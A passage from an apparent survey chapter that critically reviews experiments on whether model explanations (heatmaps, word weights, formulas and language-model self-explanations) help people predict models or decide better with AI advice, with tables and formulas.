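| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT | Weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Weights from the imitation and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% |

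None of the explanations significantly improved people's predictions. The linear model is the most informative case because its highlights came directly from the weights it used, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the result. Arora and colleagues estimate that these highlights improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 6.7. This estimate is more precise than Hase and Bansal's, but it may understate the benefit because it includes guesses from the start of the session, when participants had seen few explanations or none.

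Editing went differently. People who had seen the word list made BERT change its verdict on 32% of the test reviews, against 12% for people with no explanations, even though they no longer had the list in front of them. (The linear model's weights had a much smaller effect. They helped people lower its confidence by 3 extra points, which the text of the paper calls significant at the 5% level, but the interval in its table runs from −0.2 to 6.0.)

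Arora and colleagues suggest that participants could manipulate the model without being able to predict it because they had learned a few associations but not how these combine. A participant who knows that a word counts towards "fake" can delete it and watch the confidence fall, but predicting the verdict on a new review requires weighing that word against all the others. The word list was probably easier to apply to a new text than the other explanations because it described the model as a whole, whereas highlights cover only the words in one review.

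### A formula that people could see

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people a model's formula helps them predict its output if the formula is simple enough. Their model priced flats on the Upper West Side of New York. One version used only two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other used those two and six more. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, whether or not they could see the formula.

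After practising on ten flats, participants guessed the price the model would predict for each new one. Their error was $|m-u_m|$, where $m$ is the model's price and $u_m$ is the participant's guess. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-feature formula had the smallest errors (p < .001). The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

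Seeing the eight-feature formula had the opposite effect, even though the formula was a complete and perfectly faithful explanation of the model. In both experiments, people who saw it made larger errors in predicting the model's output than the rest, including those who saw no formula. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, but the difference was large both times.

Participants also gave their own estimate of each flat's price. On ordinary flats, people who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to the model's price than people who saw only the eight-feature formula's output. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's prices.

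Participants then saw a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which the model badly overprices because its formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. In both experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the model less than people who couldn't (p = .003 and p < .001), even though seeing it could have helped them notice the error.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out why. In one, 1,000 people priced all the flats themselves before they learned that there was a model, and the difference disappeared. This experiment also used another measure of how far people follow a model, called weight of advice:

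$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate and $u_2$ is their estimate after seeing the model's price $m$. A value of 0 means that they ignored the model, and 1 means that they adopted its price. This value was similar for the visible two-feature formula and the hidden eight-feature one. Labelling the model "Human Expert" made no significant difference either.

In the last experiment, 800 people saw the two-feature model with or without its formula. Some also saw a warning in red that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula again corrected the model less. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant, although people who saw the formula still tended to correct the model less for an even stranger flat, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet (p = .10).

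The warning's effect fits the researchers' idea of information overload, but the formula in that experiment had only two features, which is not much information. Another possibility is that people who learn a formula start using it in their own judgments. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature formula gave first estimates closer to the model's price than other people did, before they had seen that price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these participants had picked up how much the model added per bathroom and per square foot. If so, the knowledge that helped them predict the model's price could also have made its mistakes look reasonable.

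### When heatmaps help

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that predicting a linear model's output is just multiplication, so results like these may not carry over to complicated models. They tested an image classifier instead. Image classifiers are usually explained with a *heatmap* (or saliency map), a feature attribution that colours the parts of a picture that contributed most to the output.

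The study's 64 participants, all with technical backgrounds, predicted whether VGG16, a 2014 network design, would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones along with the network's outputs. Half of the participants saw heatmaps on these examples, but nobody saw one on the photograph they were judging. The heatmap group was right 60.7% of the time and the other group 55.1% (p = .045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. The heatmap group was no more confident in its predictions.

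Neither score is good. The 14 photographs included none where the network correctly found nothing, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants' mistakes came mostly from expecting the network to be right. They predicted a correct output 67% of the time, but the network was correct on only 43% of the photographs.

The heatmaps did change what people paid attention to. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84% of those named by the heatmap group had a location in the picture, such as ears or legs, compared with 55% for the other participants. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this could mislead people. A network may also respond to properties of the whole picture, such as contrast or lighting, which a heatmap can't show. Heatmaps also can't show what is missing. When the network overlooked a horse, the heatmap was usually almost blank.

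*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found that people have trouble even reading heatmaps. It tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, one for each of four possible categories, and had to pick the category the model had chosen. The researchers hid the category names so that participants couldn't use what they knew about the subject.

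People can evidently fail to find a model's answer even when the explanation contains it. A model called BagNet adds up the evidence in each category's heatmap and chooses the category with the highest total, so participants only had to pick the reddest heatmap to predict its output. On photographs of birds, they did this correctly 50% of the time when BagNet was right about the species and 30% when it was wrong, while guessing would score 25%. With Grad-CAM, a popular method that marks broad regions of a picture, they scored 69% and 54%.

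Two of the models in *HIVE* used prototypes, which were small patches of training photographs, as explanations. One of these models scored how closely each patch matched the new photograph, and its scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with people's ratings of similarity. That could be a problem for prototypes in general, since people can't reason from a resemblance they don't see. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) replies that *HIVE* was unfair to these models because it asked people for finely graded ratings of a vague quality and hid the scores that the models use.

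Kim and colleagues also showed people one prediction at a time with its explanation. In the bird task, people believed between 54% and 67% of the wrong predictions, depending on the explanation method. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, but they had no group without explanations, so people may have been just as willing to believe a prediction shown alone. Participants still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was at least 6 percentage points more accurate, or 11 points for a high-risk use such as self-driving cars.

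Colin and colleagues provide the best evidence on when heatmaps help. They recruited 1,150 people and kept those with and without explanations in separate groups. Participants trained on five pictures, predicted the model's output on seven new ones, and did this three times. They saw no heatmaps during the test, but they could look back at the training pictures, so they didn't have to rely on memory. One group saw fake heatmaps that marked whatever was eye-catching in the picture, regardless of the model, to check whether any colourful overlay would help by making people concentrate.

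There were three problems. In one, a network told wolves from huskies by looking at the background, such as snow or grass. In another, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, it distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. The table shows accuracy in the final round for some of the groups. (SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture.)

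| | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Fake heatmap | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

For the wolves and huskies, three of the six methods Colin and colleagues tried gave a significant improvement over the three rounds, and Grad-CAM was the best by a clear margin. Three methods also helped with the leaves, but Grad-CAM wasn't one of them. None of the six helped with the foxes.

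The wolf result is the most convincing. The network was wrong on half of the pictures, so people couldn't reliably predict its output by recognising the animals, and the heatmaps led them to something they could easily describe. The leaf experiment wasn't balanced in this way, so its heatmaps may have taught people to tell the leaves apart rather than anything about the network. That would also have raised their scores if the network was usually right.

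More faithful heatmaps probably wouldn't have helped people with the foxes. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and measure how far the model's score falls. Methods that did well on this test were no more useful to people than those that did worse, and if anything were slightly less useful.

Colin and colleagues think the problem is that heatmaps show which parts of an image influence the network, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap that highlights snow is enough to reveal the rule, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether the network responds to them being pointed, broad or pale. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked more alike.

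This account is sensible, but it rests on only three pairs of categories, which also differ in other ways. The researchers chose the foxes because the network confused them so often, and its mistakes may not have followed any rule simple enough to learn from 15 pictures.

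## Experiments on predicting a language model from its own explanations

People who see a heatmap or a list of word weights have to work out for themselves how the model would treat a new input. A language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, often giving a reason that applies to other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. Researchers can test self-explanations by comparing such expectations with the model's actual answers. This is counterfactual simulation again, with follow-up questions instead of altered records.

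### Drawing out what an explanation implies

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give an example of an explanation that fails this test. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't often eat pork. Anyone who read this sensible explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't.

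Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens using StrategyQA, a collection of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of general knowledge to answer. For each explanation, language models wrote ten follow-up questions that the explanation seemed to cover. Three online workers then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each follow-up, and they could use common sense to fill gaps. For example, an explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores. If the explanation said only that omnivores can eat meat, it would not imply an answer about pigs and chopsticks, and the researchers would discard that follow-up. They discarded more than 40% of the StrategyQA follow-ups for this reason.

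*Precision* is the share of the remaining follow-ups on which the model gave the answer that people inferred:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x') = o(x')\bigr]$$

Here $C$ is the set of follow-ups that people could answer from the explanation, $h(x')$ is the answer they inferred for follow-up $x'$, and $o(x')$ is the model's answer. The term in brackets is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. If people could infer answers to six follow-ups and the model's answers matched five of theirs, the precision would be 83%.

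An explanation could get a high precision just by being so narrow that it covers only near-copies of the original question. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure *generality*, which is higher when the follow-ups in $C$ differ more from one another:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs in } C$$

where $\alpha$ is a measure of how similar two questions are, such as the proportion of words they share. An explanation that humans don't eat meat would have a higher generality than one that Muslims don't eat pork, since it bears on a wider range of questions.

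Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Chen and colleagues consider this low, because guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions. Explanations the models wrote before answering were not much more precise than those they wrote afterwards. Precision was unrelated to plausibility, which suggests that training a model to write explanations people approve of wouldn't make its behaviour easier to predict.

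The measure can at least detect a very bad explanation. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83% to 38%.

However, the 80% figure doesn't measure how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. Someone who knew only that GPT-4 had answered yes about the BLT might well have expected the same answer about pork belly. The workers also weren't much like ordinary users, because they had to get at least 9 of 11 questions right on a qualifying exam and follow rules about what counts as an implication.

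Even with those rules, people often disagreed about what an explanation implied. One model's explanation was that a monkey would not outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some workers thought this implied an answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, because it shows that the model compares lifespans, while others disagreed because it doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. The workers' agreement on StrategyQA was only 0.50, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.27 on a second task, which involved choosing the better of two replies to an online post.

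GPT-4 agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.30), so Chen and colleagues accept it as a reasonable substitute. That seems fair for judging what a text implies, but GPT-4 might not make the same predictions as a person who has to guess what a model will do.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit et al., 2025) extends the method from yes-or-no questions to tasks where the model writes longer text. Predictions are harder to score in these tasks because a prediction about a whole paragraph can be partly right.

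### What 28 people gained

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the missing comparison between predictions with and without explanations. Their 28 volunteers were university students, most of whom used language models heavily. In the first phase, participants saw a StrategyQA question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they repeated the task but also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They had to choose yes or no every time, even if they had no idea.

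One question was whether you could replace the pins in a bowling alley with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, and that they are awards the game would probably damage. The follow-up question was whether you could do it if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. A careful reader could predict either answer, because this change removes GPT-4's first objection but not its second.

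Hong and Roth particularly wanted to know whether the result depends on how researchers write the follow-ups, so they used seven methods. Three used language models, and the other four each made a specific kind of change to the original question. Each figure in the table comes from 100 predictions.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
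| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changes a condition, using "if" | 36% | 40% |
| Adds a relevant fact | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word of degree, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

(The seven figures in the last column average 63.6%, so the printed total is slightly off.)

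Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve people's predictions. Their data are too weak to support this. People made 700 predictions in each phase, and the gain amounts to 14 or 15 more correct answers. If all the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.026$$

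or 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain itself. The 95% interval would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

The predictions weren't independent, because people answered the same items twice. This can make the estimate more precise, because its precision depends on how many predictions people changed. A gain of 15 correct answers would be significant at the 5% level if people changed fewer than about 60 of the 700 predictions. But each participant made many predictions, and some people are better at this than others, which makes the estimate less precise. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, no group repeated the task without explanations, so even a real gain could come from having a second try.

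Average confidence rose far more noticeably, from 3.21 to 4.38. On the labels that participants saw, that is a rise from a little above "moderately confident" to well above "confident", although they were still wrong more than a third of the time. Some of this rise may also be due to the second try and to the instructions, which encouraged participants to base their reasoning on the explanation and gave examples of how to do it. But any improvement in accuracy was much smaller than participants felt it was.

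People did worse than chance on follow-up questions that changed a condition, both with and without explanations. They probably expected a changed condition to reverse GPT-4's answer more often than it did. The instructions for the first phase listed "opposite conditions, opposite answer" as a pattern they might use. GPT-4's explanations were about the original condition, so they often didn't help people correct that expectation. One participant, asked about a dealer buying a Boeing 737, noted that the explanation depended on "if all conditions align" and that the conditions had now changed.

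Participants' written reasons also show how an explanation can improve or worsen their predictions. An explanation helped when it gave a criterion that GPT-4 then applied to the follow-up. In another case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a persuasive detail that led someone to abandon a correct prediction.

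On the three sets of follow-ups written by language models, people were right 53% of the time in both phases. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% precision that Chen and colleagues found on questions from the same dataset, because they had follow-ups written to suit each explanation and discarded those it didn't settle. Hong and Roth's language models saw only the original question and answer when they wrote the follow-ups, and people had to predict the answer to every one. Explanations may be fairly reliable on the questions they cover but still not cover many that people want to ask.

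### Why the simulated participants seemed to gain more

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models acting as simulated participants. The simulated participants improved many times more than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved by about 30 percentage points and GPT-4.1 by about 15, averaged over explanations from three different models.

Most of this difference comes from the scoring. The simulated participants could decline to guess, while the human participants couldn't, and Hong and Roth counted each refusal as an error. A program that refuses half the questions in the first phase and answers nearly all of them in the second will appear to improve greatly, even if its guesses are no more accurate than before.

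In one set of results, with GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations and follow-ups written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 48% to 81%, mostly because it answered more questions. The share it answered rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%.

Averaged over all the results for GPT-4's explanations, accuracy on answered questions rose by about 2 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3 points for GPT-4.1, close to the 2 points that people gained. These figures are rough, because the programs answered more questions in the second phase, and the added questions may have been harder. The published table also contains at least one impossible row, where a program got more questions right than it answered. The explanations did make the programs guess more often, which resembles people's increased confidence more than an increase in accuracy.

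The simulated participants also made different predictions from people. On the items that both predicted, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer as the human participant 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, agreed with people slightly less often, at 57% in both phases. Two participants answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. So even where a program and a person gain a similar amount, you can't use the program to predict which questions the person will get wrong.

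### Normalised simulatability gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is a much larger experiment on newer models, but all of its predictors are programs. It introduced a measure that allows for how well a predictor does without explanations. A predictor that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points, whereas one that starts at 60% can gain 40. If $A_0$ is accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ is accuracy with them, the most a predictor could gain is $1 - A_0$. *Normalised simulatability gain* (NSG) is the fraction of this that it does gain:

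$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0} = 1 - \frac{1 - A_1}{1 - A_0}$$

The right-hand form shows that NSG is the proportion by which explanations reduce the predictor's errors. A value of 1 means they eliminate every error, 0 means they make no difference, and a negative value means they cause more errors than they prevent. For Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, predictors were right 70.4% of the time without explanations and 81.2% with them. That gain of 10.8 points, out of a possible 29.6, gives an NSG of 36.5%.

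The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They turned records from seven datasets, including the 1994 census, into questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each question's follow-up was another record that differed in at most two features. Using existing records keeps the follow-ups realistic, whereas a program that alters features may produce a patient with medically inconsistent details.

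Five language models then tried to predict each model's answers to 7,000 follow-ups. On average, every model's explanations improved these predictions, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. The smallest models had some of the lowest NSGs, but the largest models didn't have the highest.

The same calculation for Hong and Roth's human participants gives an NSG of about 5%, with a range of roughly −8% to 18% if their predictions were independent. The questions and the models were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that explanations help people less than they help programs.

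The averages also hide some harmful explanations. In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, on the principle that the car shouldn't actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which contradicts that principle. Depending on the model, the paper classed 6% to 15% of explanations as "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. This term is a bit too strong, because the predictors could already have been wrong beforehand. But some models' explanations did make predictions worse overall on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an NSG of −30%.

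To test whether the explanations helped because they contained information about the particular model, or whether any sensible explanation would have worked as well, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer (Claude 4.5 in place of GPT-5, for example). NSG fell only slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The researchers emphasise that a model's own explanations were consistently better, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. They may be right, but about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the one it was explaining, so most of the benefit probably comes from a good general account of the problem.

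Training may help models write more predictive explanations. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a program predict the model's answers. This improved the program's predictions on ordinary follow-up questions by only 2 points, but it improved detection of when a hint planted in the question had influenced the answer by 35 points.

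### From programs to people

If a program predicts a model better after reading an explanation, the explanation must contain information useful for prediction. But a person would also have to notice that information, remember it and apply it the way the model does, and the program's score doesn't measure whether people can do this. If the program doesn't improve, the explanation might still help people, who may have background knowledge that the program lacks.

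In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the weakest of the five predictors gained 11.9 points from explanations, while the strongest gained only 4.8. Normalising narrows the gap, to an NSG of about 34% for the weakest and 23% for the strongest. If the result depends this much on which program reads the explanations, it could easily be different again for a person.

Without explanations, the predictors overestimated how often a small change in the record would change the model's answer. Much of the benefit of explanations came from correcting this mistake, which people might not make. When the answer had stayed the same, the weakest predictor wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. The strongest predictor made this mistake only 17% of the time without explanations, so it had less room to improve.

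In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations usually corrected the simulated participants in the other direction, making them less likely to repeat the model's first answer as their prediction. The effect of an explanation evidently depends as much on the mistakes a reader starts with as on what the explanation contains. To know how an explanation would affect people, you would need to know which mistakes they make without it.

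### Written reasons against quoted evidence

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares language models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The attribution method, like LIME, works by altering parts of the input. A template then turns the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions, GPT-5 mini, standing in for a human participant, tried to predict a model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation improved GPT-5 mini's accuracy, averaged over the three models.

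| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 21.5 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| Most important sentence and word, quoted | 8.6 |
| Post hoc self-explanation | 3.5 |
| Important sentence and word, rewritten fluently | 2.1 |
| Most important word, quoted | −0.3 |

The rewritten version is the most relevant to whether convincing explanations are useful. When a language model turned the same attribution results into a smoother sentence, most of the benefit disappeared. Nobody asked people whether they found the smoother sentence more convincing, but developers who want explanations to read well would be tempted to rewrite them this way.

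For one of the three models, quoting the most important sentence improved predictions by 16.9 points, while quoting sentences chosen at random improved them by 4.5.

It is less clear whether the explanations helped the simulated participant understand the model. According to the paper, the participant could see the Wikipedia passage, but the prompts in the appendix don't include it. If those prompts are complete, a quoted sentence would help simply by supplying part of a text the participant hadn't read. That would also explain why a single word helped much less, as the table shows.

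The chain-of-thought results raise a similar doubt. In the paper's example of a successful prediction, the follow-up question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model's reasoning included the fact that the passage doesn't mention any such office. That practically answers the follow-up, so the participant could predict the model's answer without learning anything about how the model works. Llama 3's chains of thought improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but they also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Hong and Roth accept that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

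These results also don't settle whether a chain of thought is generally better than a post hoc explanation. Chen and colleagues found little difference in precision, and in Hong and Roth's earlier experiment post hoc explanations were slightly more helpful to the simulated participants. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations that the Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than their chains of thought. One likely reason the results differ is that "chain of thought" covers very different texts. The Qwen 3 chains averaged 722 words, with the useful points scattered among other text, while the chains that worked well on the Wikipedia questions averaged 31 to 36 words.

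### Students in place of readers

Some studies simulate participants by training a model on explanations, instead of having a language model read an explanation and make a prediction. Pruthi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat the model being explained as a teacher and train a smaller model as its student. Hong and Roth used this approach to check their results on Wikipedia passages. They trained one student on only the teacher's answers and another on both its answers and its explanations. Both students then predicted the teacher's answers to new questions without seeing any explanations. The difference between their scores measures how much training on the explanations helped.

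This design resembles forward simulation with people, who also study explained examples and are then tested without explanations. Because the student sees no explanations during the test, it can't copy answers from them. Chain of thought was the only kind of explanation that consistently improved the student's performance, which is some evidence that its large benefit wasn't all due to answers leaking into the text.

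Quoted sentences had been the next most helpful explanation for the simulated reader, but they had no such advantage for the students. For the quoted attributions, the two methods' rankings had a weak or negative correlation. This comparison is very rough, because each correlation uses only three models and two closely related scores. But the two kinds of simulated participant disagreed about which explanations help, even though they read the same ones, so at most one can be a good guide to what people would find useful. Hong and Roth had no human participants in this experiment, and they leave open how closely a language model's predictions match a person's.

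## Experiments on decisions made with AI advice

People who use an AI system rarely need to predict its output, because they can see it. They want to make good decisions, such as when deciding whether to believe a hotel review. In experiments on AI-assisted decisions, participants see a case and the AI's prediction, with or without an explanation, and then give their own final answer. Researchers compare that answer with the truth, not with the model's output.

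### The four quantities

To show what an explanation contributed, researchers need four accuracy figures: for the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's prediction, and the person with both the prediction and an explanation. Some invented results show why:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Person with prediction | Person with prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | 60% | 80% | 74% | 74% |
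| Experiment B | 60% | 80% | 66% | 74% |

In both experiments, accuracy rose from 60% to 74% when people saw the AI's prediction with an explanation. The explanation added 8 of those 14 points in experiment B and none in experiment A, where people did just as well with the prediction alone. Without a prediction-only condition, both experiments would seem to show that explanations produced the whole gain.

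The AI's own accuracy matters for a different reason. In both experiments, people would have scored 80% by copying every prediction, so involving them made the decisions worse. *Complementary performance* means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone:

$$\text{accuracy together} > \max(\text{person alone},\ \text{AI alone})$$

An explanation can improve people's decisions without achieving this, as in experiment B. A person and an AI can also achieve it even if the explanation doesn't help.

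Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight earlier experiments on explanations and found none in which people working with an AI did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. One was the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where people were right 46% of the time alone and 74% with explanations, just short of the simulated AI's 75%.

### When the AI is far better than the person

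Another of the eight was an experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Half the reviews were genuine and came from TripAdvisor, and online workers had invented the rest. A linear model that weighted individual words classified 87% of the reviews correctly. Each group of 80 participants received a different kind of help, and each person judged 20 reviews.

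People alone were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Highlighting the model's most important words without showing its prediction helped only slightly. Showing only the prediction raised accuracy to 61.9%, and adding a heatmap of the important words raised it to 72.5%.

It probably didn't do so by helping people judge the predictions, though. When there are only two possible answers, the change in people's accuracy is

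$$\Delta = A\,\Delta a - (1-A)\,\Delta b$$

where $A$ is the AI's accuracy, $a$ is how often people follow it when it is right and $b$ is how often they follow it when it is wrong. If $A$ is 0.87 and people become 10 points more likely to follow every prediction, good or bad, they gain 8.7 points and lose 1.3. Anything that makes people more compliant will therefore look helpful, even if they don't catch a single extra error.

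In Lai and Tan's study, people who saw a heatmap agreed with 78.7% of the model's predictions and were right 72.5% of the time, which implies that they followed about 79% of the right predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. Heatmaps that highlighted random words also made people agree with the model more, although less than real ones did (73.4% agreement). A group that saw no explanation but was told that the model was about 87% accurate was right 74.6% of the time. Even a false statement that the model was 50% accurate made people follow the model more than no statement did.

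(Bansal and colleagues' table of earlier experiments gives 74.6% as the result for people and AI together in this study. The caption says that explanations improved accuracy, but that score belongs to the group without one. The table has no column for the prediction-only condition, which makes the slip easy to miss.)

### Evenly matched people and AI

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Some online workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative. Others answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. People judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, so copying the AI wasn't enough to earn it.

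Everyone who had the AI's help saw its confidence along with its prediction. About 100 people in each group saw only that, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews the results were:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Prediction and confidence | 89% |
| Prediction, confidence and highlighted words | 88% |

This is complementary performance, and people achieved it without explanations on this task and the other two. The estimate of what explanations added is unusually precise for this field. Based on the spread of scores that Bansal and colleagues report, the 95% interval for the effect of the highlighted words runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point. This result applies only to explanations added to a confidence score. No group in the experiment saw a prediction alone, and explanations might add more in that case.

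Better explanations didn't help either. The researchers tried highlighting evidence for both answers, doing so only when the AI was unsure, and replacing the AI's highlights with phrases one of them had picked by hand. On the beer reviews, 53% of participants said the hand-picked explanations were useful, compared with 38% for the AI-generated equivalent, but the participants' accuracy did not differ significantly. For the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

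*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) compared separate groups of people who made decisions without AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the study found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy.

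### What the person has to add

Equal accuracy isn't enough for complementary performance, because people and the AI might get the same cases wrong. Let $c$ be the share of cases that only the person would get right and $d$ the share that only the AI would get right. If people overrule the AI in a fraction $p$ of the first kind and a fraction $q$ of the second, then

$$\text{accuracy together} - \text{AI alone} = cp - dq$$

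(This assumes that the person keeps any answer on which they and the AI agree.) So the person must have knowledge that the model lacks, which makes $c$ greater than zero, and must recognise when that knowledge applies, which makes $p$ large compared with $q$.

The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Then $c$ is 14% and $d$ is 24%. Someone who overrules the AI in a random half of their disagreements will be right 75% of the time, less often than the AI. To beat the AI, they have to be at least 1.7 times as likely to overrule it when they are right as when they are wrong.

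Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, studied a task where people had little to add to a model's predictions. Their 72 participants predicted incomes from 1994 census records, first alone and then with the model's help. People were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. (The model's usual accuracy was 84%, but the researchers had included extra cases on which it was unsure.) When participants could see the model's confidence, they switched to its answer more often on cases where it was confident, but their final accuracy didn't improve.

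Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the fact that the same cases were hard for both people and the model. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already. When its confidence was low, people's own answers were no better than the model's, so knowing to doubt it helped them little. The researchers had tried to give half of the participants an advantage by withholding marital status from the model, but this lowered its accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the advantage was small.

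Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using bar charts of each attribute's contribution. The charts did not change people's accuracy or when they followed the model. But only nine people saw the charts, and the researchers compared them with two other groups of nine, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

Bansal and colleagues' results on book reviews fit the same explanation. People gained much less from the AI on those reviews than on the LSAT, where the AI correctly answered many questions that people found difficult.

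People may also need their own knowledge to make use of an explanation. Wang and Yin (2021) tested this in *Are Explanations Helpful?* with two tasks. In one, 782 participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 predicted whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the subject of the first task. For each of 32 questions, participants gave an initial answer, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. Some also saw one of four kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactuals, while others saw none.

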